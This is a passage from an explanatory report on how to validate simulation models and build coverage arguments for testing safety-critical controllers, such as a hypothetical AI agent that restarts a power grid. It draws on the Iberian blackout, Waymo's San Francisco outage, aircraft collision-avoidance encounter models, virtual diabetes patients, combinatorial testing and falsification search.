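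Another swing in August 2000 led Alberta to separate from the rest of the western grid. Planners' simulations had indicated that the swing would die out, according to NASPI. Engineers had to change the model again to reproduce it, mainly by correcting the data on devices that damp swings at power plants. They also adjusted the share of motors in customer demand until the model fitted both the 1996 and 2000 events, so the 2000 event became calibration data too.

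According to NERC, reconstructing the state of the grid before the 1996 outage took nearly a year, and matching the outage in a model took six more months. In the meantime, operators lowered the limit on the Oregon–California lines from 4,800 to 3,200 MW and the limit on the direct-current link from 3,100 to 2,000 MW. Successful validation was a main condition for restoring the original limits. An operator restarting a grid could be similarly cautious by reconnecting customers in smaller blocks, but the restart would take longer and substation batteries might run out.

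### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

By 2025, European grid operators shared a dynamic model of the continental grid, which they compared with measurements and updated. ENTSO-E's *SPD dynamic model v2* (2024) describes a version completed ten months before the Iberian blackout. But the blackout was a new kind, driven by overvoltage, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the briefing that accompanied the panel's full report.

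In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage twice began to oscillate. Following an agreed protocol, Spanish and French operators reconnected lines inside Spain, reduced exports and changed the control mode of the direct-current link to France. The panel concluded that these measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) uses the final report to explain this effect. Connecting a line strengthens the ties between generators and adds damping, but a lightly loaded line also produces reactive power, which raises the voltage. Lower exports reduce the load on the lines, so the lines consume less reactive power.

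Shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, can lower the voltage. Operators had disconnected some when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32, the voltage was still within its permitted range, and about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Staff could connect the rest only by hand.

Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants in Spain cut their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the local voltage, so they absorbed about 100 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) less. At 12:32:57, overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada, and with it 355 MW of generation that had been absorbing another 165 Mvar. The voltage rose further, more plants disconnected, and within 25 seconds Spain and Portugal had lost their alternating-current links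 to the rest of Europe. According to the final report, manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

That morning's security calculations had given no warning. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, all the grid operators' coordination calculations showed that the system was "N-1 secure", meaning it could survive the loss of any single component. Red Eléctrica (2025) says that its daily planning always assumed that every generator met its regulatory obligations. The panel found that several large conventional generators did not supply the required reactive power and that protection at many plants did not follow the rules or suit the grid. These failures made parameters in the planning calculations wrong, because the equations included a generator's voltage support but used the value the rules required.

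Standard security checks also leave out relay trips inside power plants. Albustami and Taha explain that these checks calculate steady voltages on the transmission grid after a fault, but not whether a relay inside a plant will trip first. Just before the Granada disconnection, the transmission voltage was 417.9 kilovolts, below the usual European limit of 420, but the relay responded to the voltage on the other side of the transformer. Albustami and Taha built a method that calculates the voltage at each relay, and in their tests it flagged every event that caused further trips. They tested it against more detailed simulations of artificial grids, not against measurements from a real cascade.

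Simulation worked better after the event. According to Power Magazine, the panel's runs indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more rotating mass in the generators would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe. However, the panel could not establish why 208 MW of small wind and solar plants reduced output or disconnected, and it lacked enough high-speed measurements to reconstruct the oscillations fully. A model cannot be checked against behaviour that no instrument recorded, and small solar systems will also be present during a restart.

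Engineers disagree about how surprising the Iberian blackout was. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) argues that the conditions were challenging but should not have been unexpected, and that the Spanish operator had already asked for rules requiring renewable plants to control voltage. Bialek's *Iberian blackout* (2026) gives the direct cause as overlooked interactions between oscillations and voltage stability. These views are compatible, because engineers knew about both oscillations and high voltage and had a remedy for each, but the remedy for one made the other worse. An assessor of a restart model should therefore ask for evidence about combinations of effects as well as about each effect alone.

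Operators made more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). EPRI warns that so many actions can impair operators' awareness of the grid's state. The software that checks a grid's security typically runs every 5 or 10 minutes, so rapid switching can outpace it. The panel calls the measures against the oscillations successful, but EPRI judges them relatively ineffective because it calculated damping close to zero. The review was sponsored by Iberdrola and Endesa, two utilities with power plants in Spain that have an interest in whether generators or the grid operator are blamed. Iberdrola also supplied much of the data. The point about speed does not depend on who is to blame, and it applies even more to an AI agent, which could send 100 commands in minutes.

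### From simulated to physical traffic

If developers train a controller inside a model, the model's errors can also carry over into the controller. Jang, Vinitsky and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *Simulation to Scaled City*. They used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to teach two automated vehicles to lead other traffic smoothly into a roundabout. They trained one version in a simulation without added errors and the other with random errors added to the vehicles' observations and actions.

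Both versions merged smoothly in simulation. The researchers then moved them, without further tuning, to a physical 1:25 scale model city at the University of Delaware. The version trained in the clean simulation crashed there and only occasionally regulated the merging traffic as it had in simulation. The version trained with errors regulated the traffic consistently and without collisions, cutting average travel time by 5 percent and the longest travel time by 22 percent.

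The miniature city had real motors, delays and sensor errors, but no human drivers, so the gap between simulation and reality could be larger on a public road. Adding random errors made the controller robust to small differences between the simulation and the physical vehicles. This method would not prepare a signal-control agent for a wildfire in which drivers cross red lights, unless the simulation included that behaviour.

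### Matching the evidence to the decision

Medical engineers often have to rely on models of things they cannot measure in a living patient. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a procedure for judging such models. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on it in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. Under both, the evidence a model needs depends on the decision it is used to make.

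The assessor first writes down the question the model will help to answer and its context of use, which is the exact role the model will play alongside other evidence. The assessor then judges the model risk, which combines model influence (the weight of the model in the decision compared with everything else) and decision consequence (the harm that would follow if the decision were wrong). Finally, the assessor sets goals for verification, validation and the relevance of the validation data to the intended use, gathers the evidence and judges whether it is sufficient.

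For the insulin agent from the first section, the question might be whether a new dosing rule could push the patient's blood sugar dangerously low. The simulated patient has moderate influence if a nurse will check the real patient every half hour and can stop the pump. If the patient will be asleep at home, the simulation may be almost the only protection, so its influence is high. Although the equations are the same, the second use needs much better evidence, including data from patients with similar kidney function and medication.

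For a restart, the procedure requires the strongest validation where data are scarcest, because a model has most influence when no other evidence exists and a second collapse would have grave consequences. The assessor still has some options. The utility can collect more relevant data, for example from a live black-start test of one plant. It can reduce the model's influence by having staff measure the voltage after each step and stop if it differs from the prediction. It can also narrow the context of use, so that the model supports energising the first line but not joining two islands.

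The grading still depends on people, and a team that wants approval can describe a model's influence as moderate to lower the standard it has to meet. That is a good reason to have someone outside the team set the grade. The FDA guidance is non-binding and covers models based on physics or other known mechanisms, not machine-learning models built from data alone. An assessor could apply it to the grid model but would need other evidence for the agent.

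### Margins and uncertainties

Nuclear weapons laboratories in the United States face a similar problem, because they have to assess whether warheads would work even though the country has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992. They use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. Scientists divide the operation of a weapon into stages and identify a quantity at each stage that must stay on the right side of a threshold. The margin M is the distance between the best estimate of that quantity and the threshold. The uncertainty U is the combined possible error in the estimate and the threshold. If M/U is greater than 1, the margin is larger than the estimated error.

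The same calculation works for a step in the restart. Suppose the agent plans to energise a line, the model predicts a peak of 412 kilovolts, and protection should trip at 440, which leaves a margin of 28 kilovolts. The engineers estimate that the line data could shift the result by 8 kilovolts, the generator's voltage control by 6 and the relay's accuracy by 4. If all these errors shift the result in the same direction, U is 18 and M/U is about 1.6. If the errors are independent, the engineers may instead take the square root of the sum of their squares. U is then about 10.8 and M/U is about 2.6 for the same grid.

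An early criticism of the method was that its users disagreed about how to calculate U. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that the three weapons laboratories applied the method in importantly different ways. A National Research Council committee later judged the framework sound but called for better treatment of uncertainty. Pilch, Trucano and Helton (2006), in *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties*, argue for keeping natural variation separate from lack of knowledge. A single ratio can hide which of the two is larger, and more measurements reduce only the lack of knowledge.

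A more basic objection is that U includes only the errors somebody thought of. Suppose a contractor left the line's relay on the wrong setting, as happened at some Spanish plants, and it trips at 420 kilovolts. The margin is then 8 kilovolts instead of 28, and M/U falls to 0.4 or 0.7, depending on how the engineers combine the errors, but they would still have reported 1.6 or 2.6. The weapons laboratories have some protection against such surprises because they can compare their models with more than a thousand past US tests, whereas a grid operator has no such record of restarts.

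The ratio is more useful for a restart if the assessor asks how large an omitted effect must be to cause a failure. In the example, subtracting the full 18-kilovolt uncertainty from the 28-kilovolt margin leaves 10 kilovolts. The engineers can then look for anything outside the model that could raise the voltage by that much, such as a reactor that fails to connect or a block of customers that drops off. If they find a plausible cause, they can lower the generator's voltage before energising the line, or check the relay's setting at the substation instead of taking it from the database.

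## Covering the possible conditions by listing or sampling them

Once engineers trust a model for a stated use, they must decide which conditions to test with it. A restart may begin on a freezing night with every line intact or on a hot afternoon with three lines out of service, and no test programme can include every possibility. A coverage argument is the reasoning from the conditions tested to a claim about all the conditions that matter.

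Makers of driverless cars rely heavily on listing the conditions in the operating domain, writing scenarios for each and testing the car in them. Engineers who work on aircraft collision avoidance and insulin pumps draw simulated cases at random from a distribution based on records. Sampling yields a failure probability, which a list does not, but it requires those records. Listing needs no past cases, which makes it appealing for a grid restart.

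### Scenarios for driverless cars

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) sets out three levels of detail at which engineers describe driving scenarios. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car cuts in on a wet motorway". A logical scenario replaces the words with ranges, for example a speed of 60 to 130 kilometres per hour and a gap of 5 to 50 metres. A concrete scenario fixes every value, so that engineers can run it in a simulator or on a test track.

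The international standard ISO 21448 deals with harm from a system that has no fault but cannot cope with its surroundings. For example, a working camera may miss a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard calls such circumstances a triggering condition. It sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers can test the scenarios they know to be hazardous and fix the system, but they also have to argue that few hazardous scenarios remain unknown, and they can't tell from a list how many are missing. Hodge and colleagues consider it infeasible to write a comprehensive set of edge cases by hand, and point out that the description of the operating domain may itself be incomplete.

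ISO 34502 provides a process for evaluating automated driving with scenarios. It groups hazards by whether they disturb the car's perception, its assessment of surrounding traffic or its control of its own motion. According to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the standard applies to limited-access highways and leaves out misuse, cybersecurity and the human-machine interface. These highways have no traffic lights and few pedestrians, so the framework is most developed for roads with fewer conditions to list.

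If a car passes every scenario on the list, that suggests it would also handle similar ones. The test doesn't give a failure rate, because the list doesn't include how often each scenario occurs. If a car fails 10 scenarios out of 10,000, those ten might occur every day or once a century.

Pooling results across conditions creates a different problem, because the combined figure is valid only for the mix of conditions in the trials. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operating domain into situations and estimates reliability separately for each. Rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night make eight situations. Suppose a component passes 3,000 trials without a failure. By the zero-failure formula, its failure probability is below about 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. But if only three of the trials took place on wet, windy nights, the upper bound for those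 nights is 63 percent at the same confidence level.

### Approval rules in late 2026

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but the legal notice for draft regulation 185 gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, and it fails if more than one-fifth of the parties object.

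According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan's representative told the forum that the UN drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. The manufacturer has to choose the scenarios and defend the choice. In *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, Foretellix interprets the text as requiring a documented method for covering reasonably foreseeable situations, along with coverage measures and targets. The company sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in a demanding interpretation.

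Officials are still working out what counts as adequate coverage. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed judging it by a combination of the driving environment, the skills the car needs, the type of scenario and the rules of the road. The Commission acknowledged in a footnote that none of these can robustly document coverage alone, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). A companion proposal encourages manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios they run, but GlobalAutoRegs notes that the revised text drops an earlier reference to statistical methods for choosing that number.

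The European Union has had its own approval rules since 2022, with a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle. It plans to lift the limit first for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 kilometres per hour. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lists the tests for this use. In one test, examiners place the smallest object the car must detect at up to eight points along the car's path. One is behind a curve, others are on ramps, and one is behind a curve on a ramp. The list evidently includes this last point because a curve and a ramp together might be harder than either alone. Approval authorities can demand further scenarios, but only if someone thinks of them.

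### Covering combinations of conditions

Combination testing replaces some of that guesswork with a rule. For the restart agent, an assessor might list ten factors: season, time of day, hours since the blackout, reservoir level, battery charge, missing measurements, damaged lines, rooftop solar output, staff on duty and the state of the neighbouring grid. If each factor has four values, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. At ten minutes per simulated restart, one computer would need about 20 years to run them all.

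Covering every pair of values takes far fewer tests. Ten factors with four values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 combinations to cover. One test sets all ten factors and so covers 45 of these combinations, which means at least 720 / 45 = 16 tests are needed. No set of 16 tests covers all 720, but a few dozen tests are enough, and one computer could run them in a working day.

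The saving in tests depends on the assumption that few factors interact to cause any one failure. If a single value or a pair of values is enough to make the agent fail, a pairwise suite will include that value or pair, but it may miss a failure that needs three particular values. Any three factors have 64 combinations of values, so a suite of 24 tests leaves at least 40 of them untried.

Software failures support the assumption quite well. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined fault reports from several kinds of software and counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each failure. The table gives the cumulative percentage of failures by number of conditions.

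| Software | One condition | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four | Up to six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

Pairwise testing would have missed 3 percent of the triggers in medical devices but 30 percent in the web server. No failure needed more than six conditions. Covering all sets of six in the restart example would take at least 4,096 tests, and in practice several times that number. A cluster of computers could still run that many.

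The evidence is weaker for physical systems. A program typically fails because a particular branch in its code handles a few inputs badly, but voltage on a grid depends on many small influences that add up. The line in the earlier example had 28 kilovolts of margin before its protection would trip. Suppose seven of the ten factors, at their worst values, each raise the voltage by 4.5 kilovolts. Six of them add 27 kilovolts, which is within the margin, but all seven add 31.5 and trip the line. If a test sets each factor to one of its four values at random, the chance that all seven are at their worst is 1 in 16,384, so a few dozen pairwise tests would almost certainly miss that combination.

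Combination testing also covers only the factors on the list. *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, from the French Ministry of Ecological Transition, treats combining the ways of describing a scenario as a step towards completeness, but leaves open how to make the selected scenarios statistically representative. The ministry's transport directorate, DGITM (2025), still describes wide coverage of situations as the major challenge for the whole approach.

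### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, had prepared for dark signals. Its cars treat them as four-way stops and sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to proceed. The company had introduced these confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

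Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account in a filing to California's utilities commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble with dark signals. At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for replies, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

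The fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo says that over 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, and that many things besides dark signals may have caused stops, including ordinary congestion. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car blocked its way, according to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The city identified 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effect of the cars from the effect of the power cut.

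A test list could have contained every condition in Waymo's account and still missed the problem. If the list had four signal states and four response times for remote help, a pairwise suite would have included a dark signal with a slow reply. The car would have stopped at the junction and waited without hitting anything, and the examiner would have recorded a pass.

A test of one car leaves out the delays that build up when many cars ask for help at once. In an invented example, remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. If the fleet sends nine, no car waits long. If it sends twelve, the backlog grows by two a minute. After an hour 120 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 12 minutes. A small rise in requests produces a large delay once demand exceeds capacity, and each waiting car can slow the traffic around it. To find this problem, the list of conditions would have had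 to include how many other cars were asking at the same moment, and the test would have had to count blocking the street as a failure.

The power cut also changed several conditions at once. It darkened the signals, increased demand for remote help and caused outages at Waymo's own facilities, which led the company to start recalling cars at about 3 p.m. Emergency calls rose by about 40 percent, and city dispatchers spent over two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, most of that time on hold. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and does not mention lost connections, so it is unclear whether the network failures contributed.

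Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. These changes address the failure Waymo found but may be less useful in other kinds of disruption. After gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July, San Francisco's mayor asked California for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). The UN rules would not have resolved the matter either, because their first version does not address remote assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*.

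The restart agent would similarly depend on telephone lines, substation staff and battery power shared with everyone else working on the blackout. An assessor who lists "slow reply from a substation" as a condition should also ask what would make 30 substations reply slowly at once.

### Simulated aircraft encounters

Aviation engineers can estimate how often a system fails because radar records how aircraft fly. ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed with MIT Lincoln Laboratory. It is the successor to TCAS, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its developers tested it in simulated encounters because they could not send thousands of aircraft towards each other.

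The encounters come from an encounter model, a statistical description of how two aircraft behave as they approach each other. In *Airspace Encounter Models for Estimating Collision Risk*, Kochenderfer, Edwards and colleagues (2010) used a large set of national radar recordings to estimate how often different altitudes, speeds, turns and climb rates occur, and which occur together. For instance, an aircraft near an airport is more likely to be descending and turning than one at cruising height. The model preserves these connections, so a computer can generate millions of new encounters that resemble the recorded ones without copying them.

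Engineers simulate each encounter with and without the avoidance system and count near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The result is a risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it).

A ratio of 1 means the system leaves the risk unchanged, and 0.1 means it removes 90 percent of the risk. Suppose a set of encounters produces 100 near collisions without the system. With it, 5 of those still happen, and the system's instructions cause 4 more in encounters that would have ended safely. The ratio is (5 + 4) / 100 = 0.09. Engineers report the near collisions the system fails to prevent separately from those it causes, because a system that causes collisions may be unacceptable even if it prevents many more.

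International aviation standards limit this ratio for systems of this type, as calculated with a standard encounter model. The limit is 0.18 when the other aircraft has no avoidance system, 0.32 when it has one but does not respond, and 0.04 when both respond. For small drones, which the ACAS sXu version serves, the standards body ASTM allows 0.18 against aircraft that broadcast their position and 0.30 against those that do not. The ratio measured for a particular version depends on the encounter set. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012), Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos report that the new approach improved safety in simulation while alerting pilots less often than TCAS.

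### Importance sampling

Near collisions are so rare that simulating encounters in their natural proportions wastes most of the effort. If 1 encounter in 10,000 ends in a near collision, engineers need about a million simulations to estimate that probability with a standard error of 10 percent. Importance sampling reduces the number. Engineers deliberately draw dangerous encounters more often than they occur, then give each result a weight to correct for it:

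estimated probability = (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

N is the number of simulated encounters, and xᵢ is one of them. I(xᵢ) is 1 if that encounter ends in a near collision and 0 otherwise. p(xᵢ) is the natural probability of drawing that encounter, and q(xᵢ) is the probability the engineers used instead.

Suppose 1 encounter in 1,000 is on a close course, and 10 percent of those end in a near collision. The engineers draw close courses half the time instead of 0.1 percent of the time, so each near collision on a close course gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. In 1,900 simulations they can expect about 95 near collisions. Multiplying 95 by 0.002 and dividing by 1,900 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000, with the same 10 percent standard error as the million simulations.

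The method can fail if the engineers are wrong about which encounters are dangerous. Suppose an unsuspected flaw causes near collisions in 1 in 10,000 ordinary encounters, which roughly doubles the true overall risk. Only 950 of the 1,900 simulations are of ordinary encounters, so there is about a 91 percent chance that none of them reveals the flaw. The engineers would then report about half the true risk, with a misleadingly small standard error.

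A clean or favourable result also depends on p, the distribution from the radar data. More simulations reduce the random error in the estimate but cannot correct an outdated encounter model. A model of airliner traffic does not describe airspace that also contains delivery drones, so its makers would have to collect new recordings.

The simulation also models pilots. The international limits assume a standard response, with the pilot beginning to follow the first instruction within about five seconds. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's order to descend while TCAS was telling them to climb. A set of encounters in which pilots always follow TCAS would not include that accident, however large the set.

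### Virtual patients

Diabetes researchers applied a similar idea to people. In January 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of algorithms that control insulin pumps. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the simulator, which contains 300 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. Each patient is a set of values for the same equations, which describe how the body absorbs a meal, responds to insulin and releases glucose from the liver. The simulator also reproduces the errors of glucose sensors and the way pumps deliver insulin.

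The variation among the virtual patients is based on measurements of real people. The meal model came from a study that used chemical tracers to follow glucose in 204 people without diabetes after a meal. The simulator's developers adjusted the resulting distribution for type 1 diabetes and drew the virtual patients from it. An algorithm that keeps all 300 within safe limits has therefore been tested on a wide range of bodies, including some that are unusually sensitive to insulin.

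The FDA accepted this evidence only as showing that an algorithm was ready for a closely supervised trial in people. Kovatchev and colleagues caution that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in patients. They present the simulator as a way to test an algorithm's stability in extreme situations and to discard poor designs early.

The rest of the evidence had to come from human trials. In an early study at three hospitals, 20 adults used an algorithm that had been tested in the simulator instead of on animals. They had 5 episodes of low blood sugar at night, compared with 23 on their usual treatment. Evidence to support everyday use took much longer to gather. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) followed 168 people living at home. The share of time that their blood sugar stayed in the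 target range rose from 61 to 71 percent with the automated system and remained at 59 percent in the control group.

The first simulator described the response to a single meal. Insulin sensitivity changes over the day, but the developers added this variation only after measuring it in patients. The transplant patient from the first section is a harder problem because the distribution contains no one like this patient. Drawing 300,000 virtual patients instead of 300 would cover the range of ordinary bodies in more detail but still wouldn't produce a case like the transplant patient.

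### What a restart sampler would need

An assessor could simulate many restarts and calculate a failure probability, as aviation engineers do. The 299 clean trials from the second section would take about two days on one computer. But the simulated restarts must begin with combinations of weather, damage, battery charge and missing measurements, drawn in realistic proportions. Radar provides those proportions for aircraft, and the tracer study provided them for meals, but there is no such record for a region that has never restarted.

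Utilities have records for some of the inputs, such as how often breakers fail to close, how demand varies with temperature and how much water is usually in the reservoir. They know much less about how these inputs vary together in a blackout.

Suppose that in a blackout, 2 percent of key substations lose their telephone link and 2 percent lose their batteries. The agent fails whenever both happen at the substation where the restart begins. If the assessor samples the two losses independently, they coincide in 0.04 percent of restarts, or 1 in 2,500, which is well below the claimed maximum of 1 failure in 100. But if the telephone equipment runs on the same batteries, the two losses always coincide and the agent fails in 2 percent of restarts, twice the claimed maximum. Both calculations use the same failure rates for the individual parts, and more simulation would only make each answer more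 precise.

Engineers could estimate how the losses are related. The resulting failure probability would be conditional on those estimates, and the assessor should repeat the calculation for the strongest connection the engineers consider plausible. In this example, visiting the site to find out what powers the telephones would reduce the uncertainty more than running another million simulated restarts.

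## Searching for failures, proving their absence, and comparing the coverage arguments

Most simulations in a random sample are of restarts that go well, and the sample must include different cases in realistic proportions, which nobody has recorded. An assessor can instead use falsification, a computer search for inputs that make a simulated system break a stated rule. A proof aims to establish that no permitted input can break the rule. Neither method strictly needs a log of past cases.

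### Searching for the smallest margin

Falsification begins by expressing the rule as a number, such as the margin between a line's peak voltage and the 440 kilovolts at which its protection trips. A negative margin means the simulated restart broke the rule. The margin also shows that a peak of 436 kilovolts is closer to failure than one of 412, a difference a pass-or-fail test would miss. The computer can then try more inputs like those that produced the higher peak.

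Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, used a language model to choose the inputs. In one of their test problems, a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 during its first 20 seconds. The search has four steps:

1. The program gives the language model the rule, the names of the inputs and their permitted ranges. The inputs are seven throttle positions and three brake pressures, spread over 50 seconds.
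2. The language model proposes ten numbers, and the simulator runs the car with them.
3. A monitor calculates the margin, which is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds, and notes when that speed occurred.
4. If the margin is negative, the search has found a failure and stops. Otherwise the program adds the result to the prompt, which holds the ten latest attempts, and the language model proposes new numbers.

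The car reached 119.6 with full throttle at only the first three points, 0.4 below the limit of 120. Full throttle throughout took it to 120.2 and broke the rule.

Random inputs never broke this rule in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. The best conventional tool from a 2025 competition needed 4.8 simulations on average to break it, and the language model broke it in its first simulation every time. If each simulated restart takes ten minutes, 1,500 take more than ten days and five take less than an hour.

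The language model ranked first or tied for first on 14 of the 21 rules in the study. Its advantage was that it could infer from the names that more throttle means more speed. Names help less when the cause of a failure is not obvious. The language model found no violations of two rules about gear changes in ten attempts of 100 simulations each. The conventional tool broke both rules in every attempt, after about nine simulations for one rule and about two for the other.

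A restart must satisfy several rules at once, and the combined margin is usually the smallest of the individual margins, so it depends on the units used. If the frequency may fall by at most 2 hertz, its margin can never exceed 2, so the voltage would not affect the search until it came within 2 kilovolts of its limit. Engineers can avoid this by dividing each margin by its permitted deviation.

Failures are also harder to find in an agent built on a language model, because it may respond differently to the same inputs. If the agent makes a fatal mistake in 5 percent of runs from a certain starting state, there is a 60 percent chance that the mistake won't occur in ten runs from that state. A 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once requires 59 runs.

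### The likeliest path to failure

Falsification may find a failure that is too improbable to matter, such as six breakers sticking in the same hour. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Researchers used it on a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system to find the most likely ways a mid-air collision could happen.

In this method, a program chooses a disturbance at each step and learns from a score. Each disturbance adds the logarithm of its probability, a negative number, to the score. A run that ends safely also takes a penalty, which is larger the further the run stayed from failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest score is the most likely one.

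Suppose the restart agent fails if one breaker sticks (a probability of 1 in 50) and one substation then stops reporting (1 in 20). This path has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a score of −6.9. The agent also fails if three breakers stick, which has a probability of 1 in 125,000 and a score of −11.7. The program should settle on the first path.

The probability of a single failure path is also a lower limit on the overall failure probability. One such path with a probability of 2 percent would refute the claim that the agent fails in at most 1 restart in 100. The limit holds only if the probabilities of the individual disturbances are right and any dependence between them is correctly accounted for.

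Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. They tested a deliberately simple collision avoidance system that can respond to only one other vessel at a time. The search program steered two other ships towards the ship under test, giving each up to five new waypoints, with turns limited to keep the courses plausible. The program had access to positions, speeds and steering commands but not to the simulation's internal workings.

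The researchers trained three learning algorithms five times each on 100 traffic situations. Training took five to seven days on average, using 64 processor cores per run. They then counted the situations in which each trained program produced a collision. Recurrent PPO, which retains information from earlier observations, produced collisions in an average of 66.8 percent of situations, compared with 65.2 percent for ordinary PPO and 51.8 percent for a third algorithm, SAC. The gap between the two versions of PPO is too small to mean much, since the results for ordinary PPO ranged from 58 to 71 percent.

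The program was steering ships to cause a collision, so these figures don't measure the probability of one at sea. The study's score also rewarded smooth courses and courses that would intercept the ship, instead of using recorded probabilities of how ships move. The collisions are therefore plausible, but the study doesn't establish how likely they are.

SAC, the weakest algorithm overall, still found a collision that the others missed. In situation 77, the ship under test was much faster than the other two ships. Both versions of PPO kept to fairly straight courses and failed to reach it, while SAC made a wide approach and a sharp turn and hit it. In situation 96, both versions of PPO caused collisions and SAC found none. An assessor who used only one of these algorithms would have classed at least one dangerous situation as safe.

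None of the programs caused a collision in situation 44 or 89. The researchers explain that the other ships were too slow, too far away or on the wrong courses to intercept. That explanation is better evidence of safety than the three failed searches, because it gives a reason no search of this kind could succeed.

The researchers also changed the avoidance system so that it turned to port instead of starboard. The rate at which a trained program caused collisions fell from 68 to 19 percent, which could be mistaken for a large improvement in safety. After further training on both versions, the program caused collisions in 55 percent of situations with either one. Most of the apparent improvement had appeared because the search was still adapted to the old system. An assessor who reruns an old search on an updated restart agent could make the same mistake.

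### Why an empty search gives no failure probability

The zero-failure formula from the second section applies to trials drawn at random from the conditions of use. In a search, each trial depends on earlier ones, and the inputs may cluster around a single near miss.

Suppose the restart agent fails whenever a certain voltage reading is false, which happens in 2 percent of restarts. If 299 simulated restarts include false readings in the right proportion, there is a 99.8 percent chance that at least one reveals the flaw. A search might find that larger blocks of customers reduce the frequency margin, and then use all 1,500 simulations to vary only block size. It would find no failures, and putting 1,500 into the formula would give an upper bound of 0.2 percent, well below the true rate of 2 percent.

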